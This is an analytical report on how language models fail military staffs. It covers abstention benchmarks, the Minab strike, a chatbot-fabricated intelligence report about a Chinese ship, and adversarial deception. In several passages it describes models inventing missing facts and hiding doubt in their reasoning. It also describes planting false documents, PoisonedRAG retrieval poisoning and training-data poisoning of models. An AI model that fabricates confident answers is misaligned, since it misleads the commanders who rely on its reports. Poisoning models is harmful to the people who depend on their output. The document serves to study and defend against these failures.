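Later models have overtaken the ones in those records. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By July, Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. On the second harness, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. These results are evidence against the view that language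 models cannot cope with an unfamiliar world.

Part of the rise comes from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and the model scored 7.8%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material, the same model scored 38.3%. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Some of what looked like an inability to handle novelty was therefore forgetting, which software can fix. For a headquarters, this means that two tools built on the same model may differ greatly in how well they adapt, depending on settings that the user never sees. Astra scored from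 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness as the testers varied how much reasoning it could do.

The breadth of the improvement is still disputed. Developers had seen the format of ARC-AGI-3 by the time they built Opus 5, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor there, but by much less. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before its first move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad game might be a fluke, which is fair. Still, *Analytic Abduction* describes exactly this case, a new combination of familiar parts, so more results like these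 would be useful.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked models on 50 computer-generated betting games, then predicted, before play began, how strong each would be on ten new ones. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. On card games with no betting, the correlation with the original ranking was still 0.83. So the model that does best in an exercise is likely to be among the best against a new enemy, and tests are a sensible way to choose a model. However, a ranking does not show how often the best model will be wrong, because all the models could get worse together and keep their order.

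The larger gap is between any of these games and a war. A player in ARC-AGI-3 can press a button, see what happens and press it again. The rules stay fixed, the goal can be reached, and a wrong guess uses up a move. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A staff asking about a new enemy tactic can usually submit only one set of reports and get one answer. Testing a guess can put lives at risk and take days to give a result, and the enemy may change the rules after seeing the first test. Astra's score is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar system by acting on it, but much weaker evidence that a model will recognize from three written reports that a familiar system has changed.

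Military tests have mostly measured things other than how a model's errors change when the enemy does something new. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models in different regions to see how often each model would strike civilian targets. The study does not score answers as right or wrong, on the grounds that such decisions rarely have a single right answer. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decisions, notes that most evaluations in the field measure tactical success and calls for tests of legal and ethical limits. Both concerns are reasonable, but a commander who wants to know how much accuracy a model loses against an unfamiliar enemy has to rely on evidence from medicine and games.

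*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses games whose rules contradict common sense, including one where stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. It changes how the situation looks from one round to the next but keeps the rule the same. A military version would do the reverse by keeping the usual look of the reports, changing what they mean, and counting how many answers change too.

### Rarer errors, and harder ones to see

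A model that adapts better should make fewer errors when the enemy does something new. The remaining errors could also be harder to notice, depending on which errors disappear first.

Suppose a staff asks 20 questions about a new enemy tactic. An older model gets 15 of them wrong. Ten of those wrong answers are visibly muddled, because they contradict a report or change theory halfway through. The staff catches those ten and acts on the other five. A newer model gets only five wrong, but all five sound coherent, so the staff acts on all of them. The newer model is far more accurate on the new tactic, but the harm is the same, and the staff no longer has the ten muddled answers that used to alert it that something had changed. If two-thirds of the newer model's errors were still muddled, the staff would act on only one or two.

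Nobody seems to have measured which of these is closer to the truth. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 show that both styles of failure exist, but they are of the same generation, so the contrast between them does not show a trend. One of Astra's results suggests that errors are getting harder to see. On the harness where it scored 99.9%, the model keeps a record of its reasoning that even ARC Prize cannot read. ARC Prize could trace the older models' mistakes step by step because it could read their reasoning. If the best performance comes with hidden reasoning, a reviewer will have less evidence to work from when the model fails. It is most reasonable to expect errors to become clearly rarer and probably somewhat harder to see. Later sections discuss two possible remedies: having the model flag evidence that fits no known pattern, and using separate software to flag unfamiliar inputs.

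### Staffs without a model

Staffs without a language model also misread new tactics. In October 1973, Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of Sagger guided anti-tank missiles. Israeli intelligence knew the Sagger, and Israeli troops had faced it before, but the Egyptians now brought more of them and used them differently, with dug-in infantry firing missiles at long range and rocket grenades up close. Israeli tank crews had won in 1967 by charging, often with little infantry or artillery support. They charged again on October 8 and lost heavily, although historians disagree about how many of the tanks were lost to missiles. Every part of the Egyptian tactic was familiar, but experienced officers mistook the combination for something they had beaten before.

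The fair comparison is therefore between a staff with a model and a staff without one, which is also prone to this error. A model may even help, since it can list more explanations for two burned trucks than a tired captain can, and do so faster. CSET is more cautious and suggests that traditional intelligence methods may be more useful where combat data is scarce, because analysts can understand the context better.

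Within days, the Israeli crews had learned to watch for launchers and bring up artillery and infantry, and the survivors did not need reminding. A model seems to be at a disadvantage here because losing a convoy does not change its training. Unless somebody adds the lesson to its documents or prompt, it will give the same answer again.

The other difference is that officers in separate headquarters have different experience. One of them may have an uneasy sense that the pieces look familiar but fit together wrongly, and may argue with neighboring headquarters about it. *Analytic Abduction* says expert analysts have long recognized this feeling. If every headquarters gives the same reports to the same model, they are likely to get much the same misreading at the same time, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

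## What happens when information is missing, old or contradictory?

A staff that knows its enemy's tactics well can still get bad answers from a model if the model is working from poor reports. Radios fail, patrols report late, and two observers describe the same village differently. Information is degraded when it is missing, late, outdated, garbled or contradictory without anyone meaning to mislead. False reports planted by an enemy are a different problem. Reports in an exercise usually agree, so a staff may have had much less practice with degraded information than it will need in a war.

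Suppose a staff asks a model whether a certain bridge will carry its tanks tomorrow. Four conditions can lead to a bad answer:

| Condition | What the model has to work with | What it may write |
|---|---|---|
| Missing report | Nothing about this bridge | The bridge will carry tanks, as bridges on main roads usually do |
| Outdated report | An engineer's inspection from three weeks ago | The bridge carries tanks |
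| Contradictory reports | An engineer's report that it will hold, and a drone pilot's report that a span is down | The bridge is damaged but passable |
| Lost connection | A smaller model on a local computer, with a copy of last night's documents | Any of the above |

Any of these answers could turn out to be true, but they read like reports when they are partly guesses. This matters because the staff's next step depends on whether the information is missing, old or contradictory. A missing report may call for a patrol, while two contradictory reports may need only a radio call to ask when each observer looked.

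### Missing reports

The right response to a missing report is often abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence does not settle the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested how well 20 models do this on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting the facts that came before the final question in ordinary math and science problems. A model passed if it said that it could not answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. A small language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

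The models almost always abstained on one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer. On a set of medical questions that left out patient details, they almost never abstained when they should have. A staff's questions are usually more like the medical ones, because somebody knows whether the bridge is standing, for example, but that information hasn't reached the file. Larger models did little better. Within Meta's Llama family, increasing the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from 8 billion to 405 billion had almost no effect on abstention.

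Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, or declining to answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than versions without the reasoning training. They often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning contained doubts. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on reasoning problems but generally even less likely to abstain.

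The likely explanation is that developers typically reward models in this training when the final answer matches a known correct one. A model that guesses and is right one time in five gets some reward on average, while a model that answers "I can't tell" gets none. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed another family of models through its stages of training and found that the models abstained less after the stage that used such rewards.

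*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could recognize internally whether a problem was solvable, but often failed to abstain when it was not. So a model's working may contain doubt that a staff needs to know about but that never appears in the draft an officer reads.

These results come from models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the two reasoning models in the comparison were modest open ones, so the 24% figure should not be applied to models in use today. Standing instructions to admit uncertainty raised abstention in the tests, although the researchers doubt that instructions can fix the underlying weakness. A staff can easily repeat the test on its current model by deleting one report from a file, asking a question that depends on it, and checking whether the model flags the missing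 information.

When the models in the study abstained, they were generally right to. An abstention is therefore a good sign that information is missing, but an answer is a much weaker sign that nothing is missing, and it becomes weaker as more reports go missing. To use invented figures, suppose a model abstains on half of the questions that lack a key report and on 2.5% of the others. If 20 of 100 questions in an exercise lack a report, the model abstains on 12, and 10 of its 88 answers (11%) are guesses. If 60 of 100 questions in a war lack a report, the same model abstains on 31, and 30 of its 69 answers (43%) are guesses.

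Some of those guesses will be right, because what is usual is often true. But an officer who learned in the exercise that the model abstains when it lacks the information would now be relying on guesses four times as often. The officer does get a warning in this example, because abstentions have more than doubled. This should make the officer more suspicious of the answers the model still gives, though it would be natural to treat each abstention as a nuisance and move on to the next question.

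### Outdated reports

How quickly a report becomes outdated depends on its subject. An enemy rocket launcher may move several times a day, while a bridge stays in place unless it is destroyed. If half of all launchers leave their reported position within six hours, and the rest keep leaving at the same rate, a report has an 89% chance of still being right after one hour and a 6% chance after a day. Because summaries leave out details, a model may reduce both the hour-old and the day-old report to "the launcher is at the crossroads," omitting the date given in the source.

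*AbstentionBench* also included questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. On those questions, models with higher overall accuracy tended to abstain less. A staff that picks the most accurate model should not assume it is also the best at detecting outdated information.

In the gravest recent case of outdated information, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation. Other counts of the dead are higher. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform after press reports in March that the United States was responsible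 and had used outdated targeting data. The case did not necessarily involve a language model's error.

An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. People reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the database.

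It is unclear what AI contributed to the school strike in Minab. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime." Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The role of Claude, the language model then used in the Maven targeting system, is also unclear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently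 decided to attack the school.

In the Bloomberg account, officials said that some personnel at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, those personnel were relying on the absence of a warning, a cue that is easy to overlook. An officer who believes that the software checks dates will treat a target with no warning as one that passed the check, whether or not the software checks them.

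According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, however, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for the sake of speed. Both accounts could be true if they describe different people or different software.

Even rare errors in old records can do terrible harm when a force acts on many records quickly. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Suppose that one site in 1,000 changes its use each year and that every record on a list of 1,000 targets is seven years old. About seven of the targets would no longer be what the record says. Someone who spot-checked 50 of the 1,000 would have about a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong, and would then probably conclude that the list was sound.

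### Contradictory reports

*AbstentionBench* has no category for documents that contradict each other, so its results apply only indirectly here. The way models write text suggests two possible errors. A model may adopt one report and leave out the other, or it may write a sentence that accommodates both, such as "damaged but passable", even though the engineer did not report damage and the drone pilot did not report that anyone could cross.

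The compromise is probably harder to catch than leaving out the drone pilot's report, because anyone who has seen that report will object if it is missing. The compromise cites both reports, and a reader who looks up either one will find that it partly supports the compromise. The compromise also looks like agreement between sources, which staff learn in exercises to take as a sign of truth.

Some contradictions disappear once somebody compares the times of the reports. If an engineer found a bridge standing at six in the morning and a drone showed it down at nine, both may have been right, and the bridge is down. A summary that omits the times makes a change in conditions look like a disagreement between sources.

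Other contradictions never reach the model. The 2019 note on Minab contradicted the target database for years, but the database's own record was consistent. A model connected only to that database would have had no contradiction to resolve, however good it was at resolving them. The same can happen inside a single headquarters if the drone pilot wrote "span down at grid 417" without using the word "bridge", because the retrieval software may miss that report.

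People also smooth over conflicting accounts. In the published accounts of Minab, some officials blame human error, others blame heavy dependence on AI, and there are two stories about warnings. Nobody has established that AI played a limited part, but a writer could easily summarize the accounts that way because it sounds balanced.

But a human analyst who has spoken to both observers can usually say which one she believed and why. A model can produce reasons if a user asks for them, but it has had no contact with either observer. It can take into account that the drone pilot has been wrong twice this week only if somebody wrote that down.

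### Lost connections

The strongest language models run in large data centers, so a field headquarters reaches them over a network. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to presume that jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons will leave most future operations with poor connectivity or none. Companies that sell AI to the military helped pay for the report, but the jamming in Ukraine is reason enough to take its warning seriously.

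A staff that loses its connection can fall back on a smaller model running on a local computer, a copy of the data saved before the cut, or both. The smaller model will generally know less and make more mistakes, and it may not admit ignorance any more often. In *AbstentionBench*, the smallest Llama model abstained about as well as the largest. That result may not hold for the models that staffs carry into the field, because the tests used older models and questions with no answer, which are not quite the same as questions that are merely too hard for a small model.

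Saved data can also mislead during an outage. Every report in it may have been correct when the connection failed, but all of them become outdated, and no new reports arrive to contradict them. The model's answers may therefore become more consistent during the outage than they were before it.

A staff can allow for all this if it knows its connection is down, so the worst case is when it doesn't know. Something similar happened aboard USS Gettysburg, though without a language model, on the night the cruiser shot down an American fighter. Link 16, the data network through which US ships and aircraft share positions and identities, was down from about six in the evening until just after nine. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) quotes the phrase "expectation and false belief" to describe the crew's assumption that Link 16 and the ship's IFF were working properly. Observers on the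 cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets the ship later targeted were marked "unknown" rather than "friendly."

A crew that knew about the outage could have taken "unknown" to mean that the ship had lost one of its main ways of recognizing friends. To a crew that believed the network was working, it meant that the network had failed to recognize the aircraft, which is far more alarming. A chatbot could mislead a staff in the same way if it switched to a local model and last night's data without telling them, because its answers would still appear in the same window and in similar prose.

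### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, many people in its armed forces received an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to the report, the ship's cargo included components for a nuclear weapons program. The claim was false and had come from a chatbot. CNN reported this on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and other outlets have repeated the details.

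The analyst who wrote the intelligence report worked for Special Operations Command. The command's Pacific branch, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, and the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, with public information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

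Commanders took the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, so they stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and another said it had "almost started a war."

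This account rests on four anonymous sources. The Indian Express notes that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch responded to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better model would have avoided the mistake. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick." The actual cargo is also unknown, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no information on which checks the report went through or whether the analyst realized that the chatbot had introduced an error.

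Nobody has reported that China or anyone else planted false information, and the accounts don't show that the information was poor. A manifest usually describes goods in a few words without explaining their purpose, so the chatbot may have filled that gap with a plausible one. It could equally have misread something clear. There is also no public evidence of how the analyst had been trained to use such a tool, so we cannot conclude from this case that a habit from an exercise caused the mistake.

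The case is much better evidence about the people who received the report. The Maritime Executive described it as "formatted like any other," and Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account, describes the standard intelligence report as the kind of document that military officials trust. They have had good reason to trust it, because writing one used to take an analyst some hours with the sources, and analysts often discover that a finding is weak when they have to write down what supports each line. The format was never proof of those checks, but it was hard to produce without doing some of them.

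The likelihood ratio introduced earlier shows the loss. Suppose analysts finish a formatted report for 90% of their sound findings but only 30% of their unsound ones, because they notice the problem while writing. A sound finding is then three times as likely as an unsound one to appear in the format, so a commander is right to be reassured by it. If software can put any finding into the format within seconds, both figures may rise to nearly 100%. The ratio would then fall to about 1, and the commander could no longer use the format to judge whether a finding is sound, even though the page would look the same as before.

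The second use of AI therefore did as much damage as the first. If someone had pasted the claim about nuclear components into an email and labeled it as a chatbot's, somebody would probably have checked the manifest. A record of each statement's source, attached to the report, might have had the same effect. Readers of the finished document could not easily distinguish what the intercepts contained from what the chatbot had concluded.

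Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the error, which fits that view. But the view rests on a few people's accounts, and the commanders who accepted the report were presumably experienced too.

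The check worked this time, though very late. Officials are careful about boarding a Chinese ship, but they might have missed a similar mistake about a warehouse or a truck. One of CNN's sources said that comparable errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, which has no common standard for verifying what these tools produce. According to TechRadar, people sent GenAI.mil tens of millions of prompts in five months. Nobody can estimate from the reported cases how often such errors happen, because only the errors that someone caught can be counted.

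## What happens when the enemy is trying to deceive?

As far as anyone has reported, nobody planted the false claim about the Chinese ship. An enemy who does plant a claim can choose its subject, timing and form to fit what the staff already trusts. Unlike random errors, which fall on all subjects alike, an enemy's false reports concentrate on the subjects where a wrong answer does the most damage.

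### Hiding and showing

Deception covers more than lying. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) defines it broadly as manipulating appearances so that they convey a false reality, whether by withholding information or by putting out wrong information. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, built a theory on the same division in a 1982 article. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, still uses his list of six tricks. Three of them hide something real:

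- Masking makes it hard to see, as a net does for a tank.
- Repackaging makes it look like something else, such as a missile launcher built to resemble a delivery truck.
- Dazzling surrounds it with confusion. Ten sites transmit like a headquarters, and one of them is the headquarters.

The other three show something false. Mimicking copies a real thing, for example with an inflatable rubber tank. Inventing creates something that never existed, such as an army corps with its own radio traffic and shoulder patches. Decoying draws attention elsewhere, for example with a small attack in the wrong place. A serious deception needs to hide what is real as well as show what is false, because rubber tanks in the north achieve little if the real ones are visible in the south.

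In the same year as Whaley, Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig separated deceptions that leave the target unsure from deceptions that make the target sure of the wrong thing. When reports contradict each other, a language model at least has a basis for warning the staff that the evidence doesn't settle the question, although the previous section showed that it may not do so. Consistent false reports provide no basis for that warning.

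Writers on deception also advise working with what the target already believes, because it is generally easier to maintain an enemy's existing belief than to persuade him of a new one. US Army doctrine calls this Magruder's principle. British planners followed it in the Falklands in 1982. They thought the Argentinians would expect an American-style landing near the capital, Port Stanley, so they encouraged that expectation and landed at San Carlos, on the other side of the island.

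A language model makes the principle easier to apply, because the model and its user both already lean toward the familiar explanation.

### Egypt's exercises in 1973

The best-known modern example is Egypt's attack across the Suez Canal on October 6, 1973. It began the war in which Israeli tank crews misread the Sagger missile.

Israeli military intelligence had a theory, later known as "the Concept," that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Good sources supported the theory, and for some years it was probably right. In October 1972, President Anwar Sadat decided on a smaller war. His army would take a strip of land about eight to twelve kilometers wide on the far bank of the Suez Canal and hold it under the cover of air-defense missiles it already had. This plan didn't need the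 long-range weapons, so the theory was now out of date, but Israeli military intelligence kept using it.

Egyptian planners studied Israeli leaders' press interviews, learned what those leaders believed, and worked to reinforce those beliefs. They let foreign reporters hear that Egyptian equipment was in poor repair after Soviet advisers left in 1972. They also leaked rumors of quarrels with Syria.

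Egypt's regular exercises also helped to deceive Israel. The Egyptian army had held large maneuvers in spring and autumn since 1968. In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was moving artillery and bridging equipment to the canal and meant to attack. The Israeli army went on alert and began mobilizing. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said that war was very unlikely, and no war came. Historians don't know whether Egypt had intended to attack that May, but the episode raised Zeira's standing, and those who explained Egypt's preparations as an exercise had been right again.

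The autumn exercise, Tahrir 41, began on October 1. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on September 27 and released many of them on October 4, as an army does in an exercise. Convoys carried bridging equipment to the canal, hid some of it there, and drove back. Units used open radio channels, which Israel was sure to hear, to collect the names of soldiers who wanted to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. On the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers fishing and swimming.

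Most Egyptian officers also did not know when the attack would come. Division commanders learned the date on October 3, and brigade and battalion commanders on October 5. If an Israeli listener had overheard two battalion commanders grumbling about the exercise on October 2, the commanders would have been sincere, and they would have passed any test of whether they sounded truthful.

Israeli planners had counted on 24 to 48 hours' warning. They got about ten hours, too little time to bring most of the reserves to the front. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

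Historians agree that Israel was surprised but disagree about how much the deception contributed. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, describes a plan that began on October 26, 1972, and covered politics, the media and the home front as well as the army. Sheffy, in *Overcoming Strategic Weakness*, asks whether the deception was that skilled or played only a minor part in Cairo's plans. The Egyptian archives that might settle the question remain closed. Zeira later argued that Israel's best agent in Cairo, Ashraf Marwan, had been working for Egypt, but the historian Uri Bar-Joseph rejects this claim.

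Bar-Joseph puts more weight on Israeli leaders' misplaced trust in secret listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection." According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), which summarizes his argument, the prime minister and the defense minister were certain the devices would reveal any move toward war and did not know they were turned off. One device had fallen into Egyptian hands, and Israeli officials had limited the use of the others to protect them. *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), which draws on declassified documents, finds that the leaders miscommunicated about whether the system was working. If so, the devices' silence reassured them, much as the absence of a warning from Maven reportedly reassured some American officers.

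Israel also had true warnings. King Hussein of Jordan had given one in person, and on the night of October 4 Israeli signals intelligence learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. Israel's belief persisted despite this evidence, so Egypt may not have had to do much to sustain it. This makes the case less impressive as a deception, but it should still worry a staff, since an enemy may only have to avoid exposing a mistake the staff is already making.

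### How one deception becomes three sources

Suppose an enemy plans to cross a river in the south and wants the defenders to expect the crossing in the north. It parks a few trucks in a northern wood and has their radios transmit signals like those of a division headquarters. Nearby, its soldiers leave dummy bridging equipment under nets that don't quite cover it.

A brigade's intercept team reports a division headquarters in the wood. The brigade sends a drone, which photographs bridging equipment. A language model summarizes both reports, and the brigade shares the summary with a neighboring brigade. The neighbor's model uses the summary to write an assessment that mentions bridging equipment in the north. By the next morning, that assessment is in the first brigade's own files. When an officer there asks where the enemy will cross, the brigade's model answers that a northern crossing is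 likely, citing an intercept, a photograph and the neighboring brigade.

Each text in this chain accurately reflects the one before it. An officer who checks the citations will find that the intercept report exists and matches the model's account of it, that the photograph shows what looks like a bridge, and that the neighboring brigade did write that sentence. As with the convoy, comparing the answer with the documents does not reveal the error, but here the error arose before the model saw anything, when the first report described a truck that transmits like a headquarters as a "division headquarters." Finding it requires observing the objects themselves, for example with a patrol near the wood or a sensor that can tell painted plywood from steel.

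The three citations are also much weaker evidence than they seem. The third is a copy, and the first two describe the same performance. Suppose the officer initially estimates a 20% chance that the enemy will cross in the north, and a sighting of bridges is four times as likely if the enemy will cross there as if it won't. One sighting raises the estimate to 50%. Three independent sightings would raise it to 94%, but three reports of one sighting leave it at 50%. If the enemy would stage the same sighting as a distraction, even 50% is too high.

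Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a similar hypothetical chain that involves no enemy. One AI tool summarizes a fictional missile strike in an exercise, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, and an officer receives three consistent products that all come from one invented event. Something similar happened in November 1979, when a recorded attack scenario spread beyond the headquarters of North American air defense and American aircraft took off to meet an attack that did not exist. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes.

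People repeated each other's reports long before software did, and intelligence services call the result circular reporting. A language model makes it easier to produce and harder to see. An analyst who copies another analyst's sentence tends to leave its odd wording in place, so a reader may recognize it the second time, but a model rewrites the sentence and removes that clue.

### Sensors, documents, the web and training data

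The dummy bridges deceived a sensor. An enemy can also plant false information in the documents a staff collects, on the open web, or in a model's training text.

Deceiving sensors is the oldest method and requires no knowledge of the software. It takes fuel, plywood and soldiers' time, and the enemy can aim it at a single place and day. The language model receives only a written description of what the sensor detected, produced by a person or another program. That description usually leaves out the shadows and tire tracks that might have exposed a dummy.

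False documents include forged orders left for a patrol to find, statements from prisoners with a prepared story, and messages meant to be intercepted. A model that translates and summarizes these documents removes some protection against deception. A wrong stamp or a phrase no native speaker would use may reveal that an order is forged, but its summary reads like everything else in the file, so an officer who reads only the summary can't catch these mistakes.

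Planting false material on the open web is easier still, because an enemy can publish there without getting near a headquarters. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so militaries are pushed to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public material, which leaves them more exposed. AI also makes it much easier to produce false material in quantity, such as synthetic pictures and forged papers.

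China seems interested both in software that informs its decisions and in tools for deception. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 public requests from the Chinese military to companies in 2023 and 2024. Some asked for systems that would collect news, social media and business data to predict events and support strategic decisions. Others asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes, which are realistic false images, audio or video. The requests, mostly with small budgets, show what the military wanted, not what it received. Probasco and colleagues also urge the United States to invest in deceiving Chinese sensors, so each country has reason to expect the other to feed its software false information.

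Unlike the other methods, data poisoning, or corrupting training data, has to happen months or years before anyone uses the model, when the attacker can't know what a staff will ask. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an opinion piece by a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison its rivals' military AI, and predicts that rivals will try the same. Where it gets specific, it claims only that poisoning might make misidentification more likely, and says it would not guarantee it. Most of its examples concern programs that recognize vehicles or terrain. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has poisoned a language model that a military staff uses.

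Once a war has begun, false documents and web pages are probably the more pressing worry for a staff, because an enemy can aim them at this week's decision and adjust them if they fail.

### Models given false documents

The clearest experiments again come from medicine, because doctors' notes, like military reports, are short, formal and full of facts that the reader has to take on trust. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published one such experiment in *Communications Medicine* in 2025. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease, and gave them to six models.

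The six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A warning in the prompt about possible inaccuracies lowered the average from 66% to 44%. With the warning, GPT-4o, the best of the six, still repeated or elaborated on the detail in 23% of cases, down from 53%.

A larger study from the same hospital group, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, tested 20 models on false medical claims. The models accepted about 32% of the claims overall. They accepted about 47% when the researchers put a false recommendation into a realistic hospital discharge note, and about 9% when the false claims came from social media.

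Models may accept false claims more readily in a professional format, as commanders do, but this may explain only part of the result. The two groups of claims also differed in content. Health myths on social media are often famous, and a model's training text will contain many articles refuting them, while a false line in a discharge note is new. Either explanation is bad news for a headquarters, because a planted military report would be both formal and new.

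These experiments used one false document at a time. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), from researchers at the University of North Carolina, tested models on questions that each came with several documents, some correct, some false and some irrelevant. Some questions had more than one right answer, for instance because two people shared a name. A model had to give all the right answers and none of the false ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 did this about 33% of the time.

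As a remedy, the same researchers gave each document to a separate copy of a model, had the copies debate for several rounds, and had another copy combine the results. On a different test, where the task was to reject misinformation, this raised Llama's score by up to 16 percentage points. Keeping the documents apart probably helps because a false one can't affect how the others are read. It would not have helped with the dummy bridges, since all three documents would have pointed to the north.

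A few false documents can be enough to mislead a model. In *PoisonedRAG*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, researchers added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, and models gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. The danger therefore depends on the share of false texts among the few passages that the search software gives the model, rather than their share of the whole collection.

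All of this work tested older models, and the stronger ones that have replaced them may do better. A model can reject an invented disease because it knows the real ones, but it has no comparable knowledge of whether the enemy's 4th Brigade moved last night, and better reasoning doesn't supply it. The medical figures may therefore overstate how often current models would be fooled on medical questions but understate how often they would be fooled by fresh battlefield reports.

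### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian sites unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper, is the largest known attempt to fill the open web with material that chatbots might pick up. The sites, in dozens of languages, mostly republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and the research group suggested that they might be aimed at the software that collects text for language models.

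NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested this in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about each of 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of their answers, and some cited the network's sites as sources.

Alyukov and colleagues reached a very different result in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August. They asked four chatbots about claims that the Pravda network promotes. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and about 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to say that the claim was unproven. The references came mostly on subjects where little else was available. The researchers attributed this more to "data voids," topics on which reliable sources have published almost nothing, than to successful manipulation of the models.

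The two results conflict less than they seem to. Some of NewsGuard's questions were leading, and others were worded as someone trying to spread the story would word them. These questions fairly test whether a chatbot can be led to repeat a falsehood, but they are a weaker measure of how often one volunteers it. Neither study shows that the network has changed what models learned in training, since a chatbot that searches the web can cite a site it has just found. On ordinary political questions, the lower figure is probably closer to what most people encounter.

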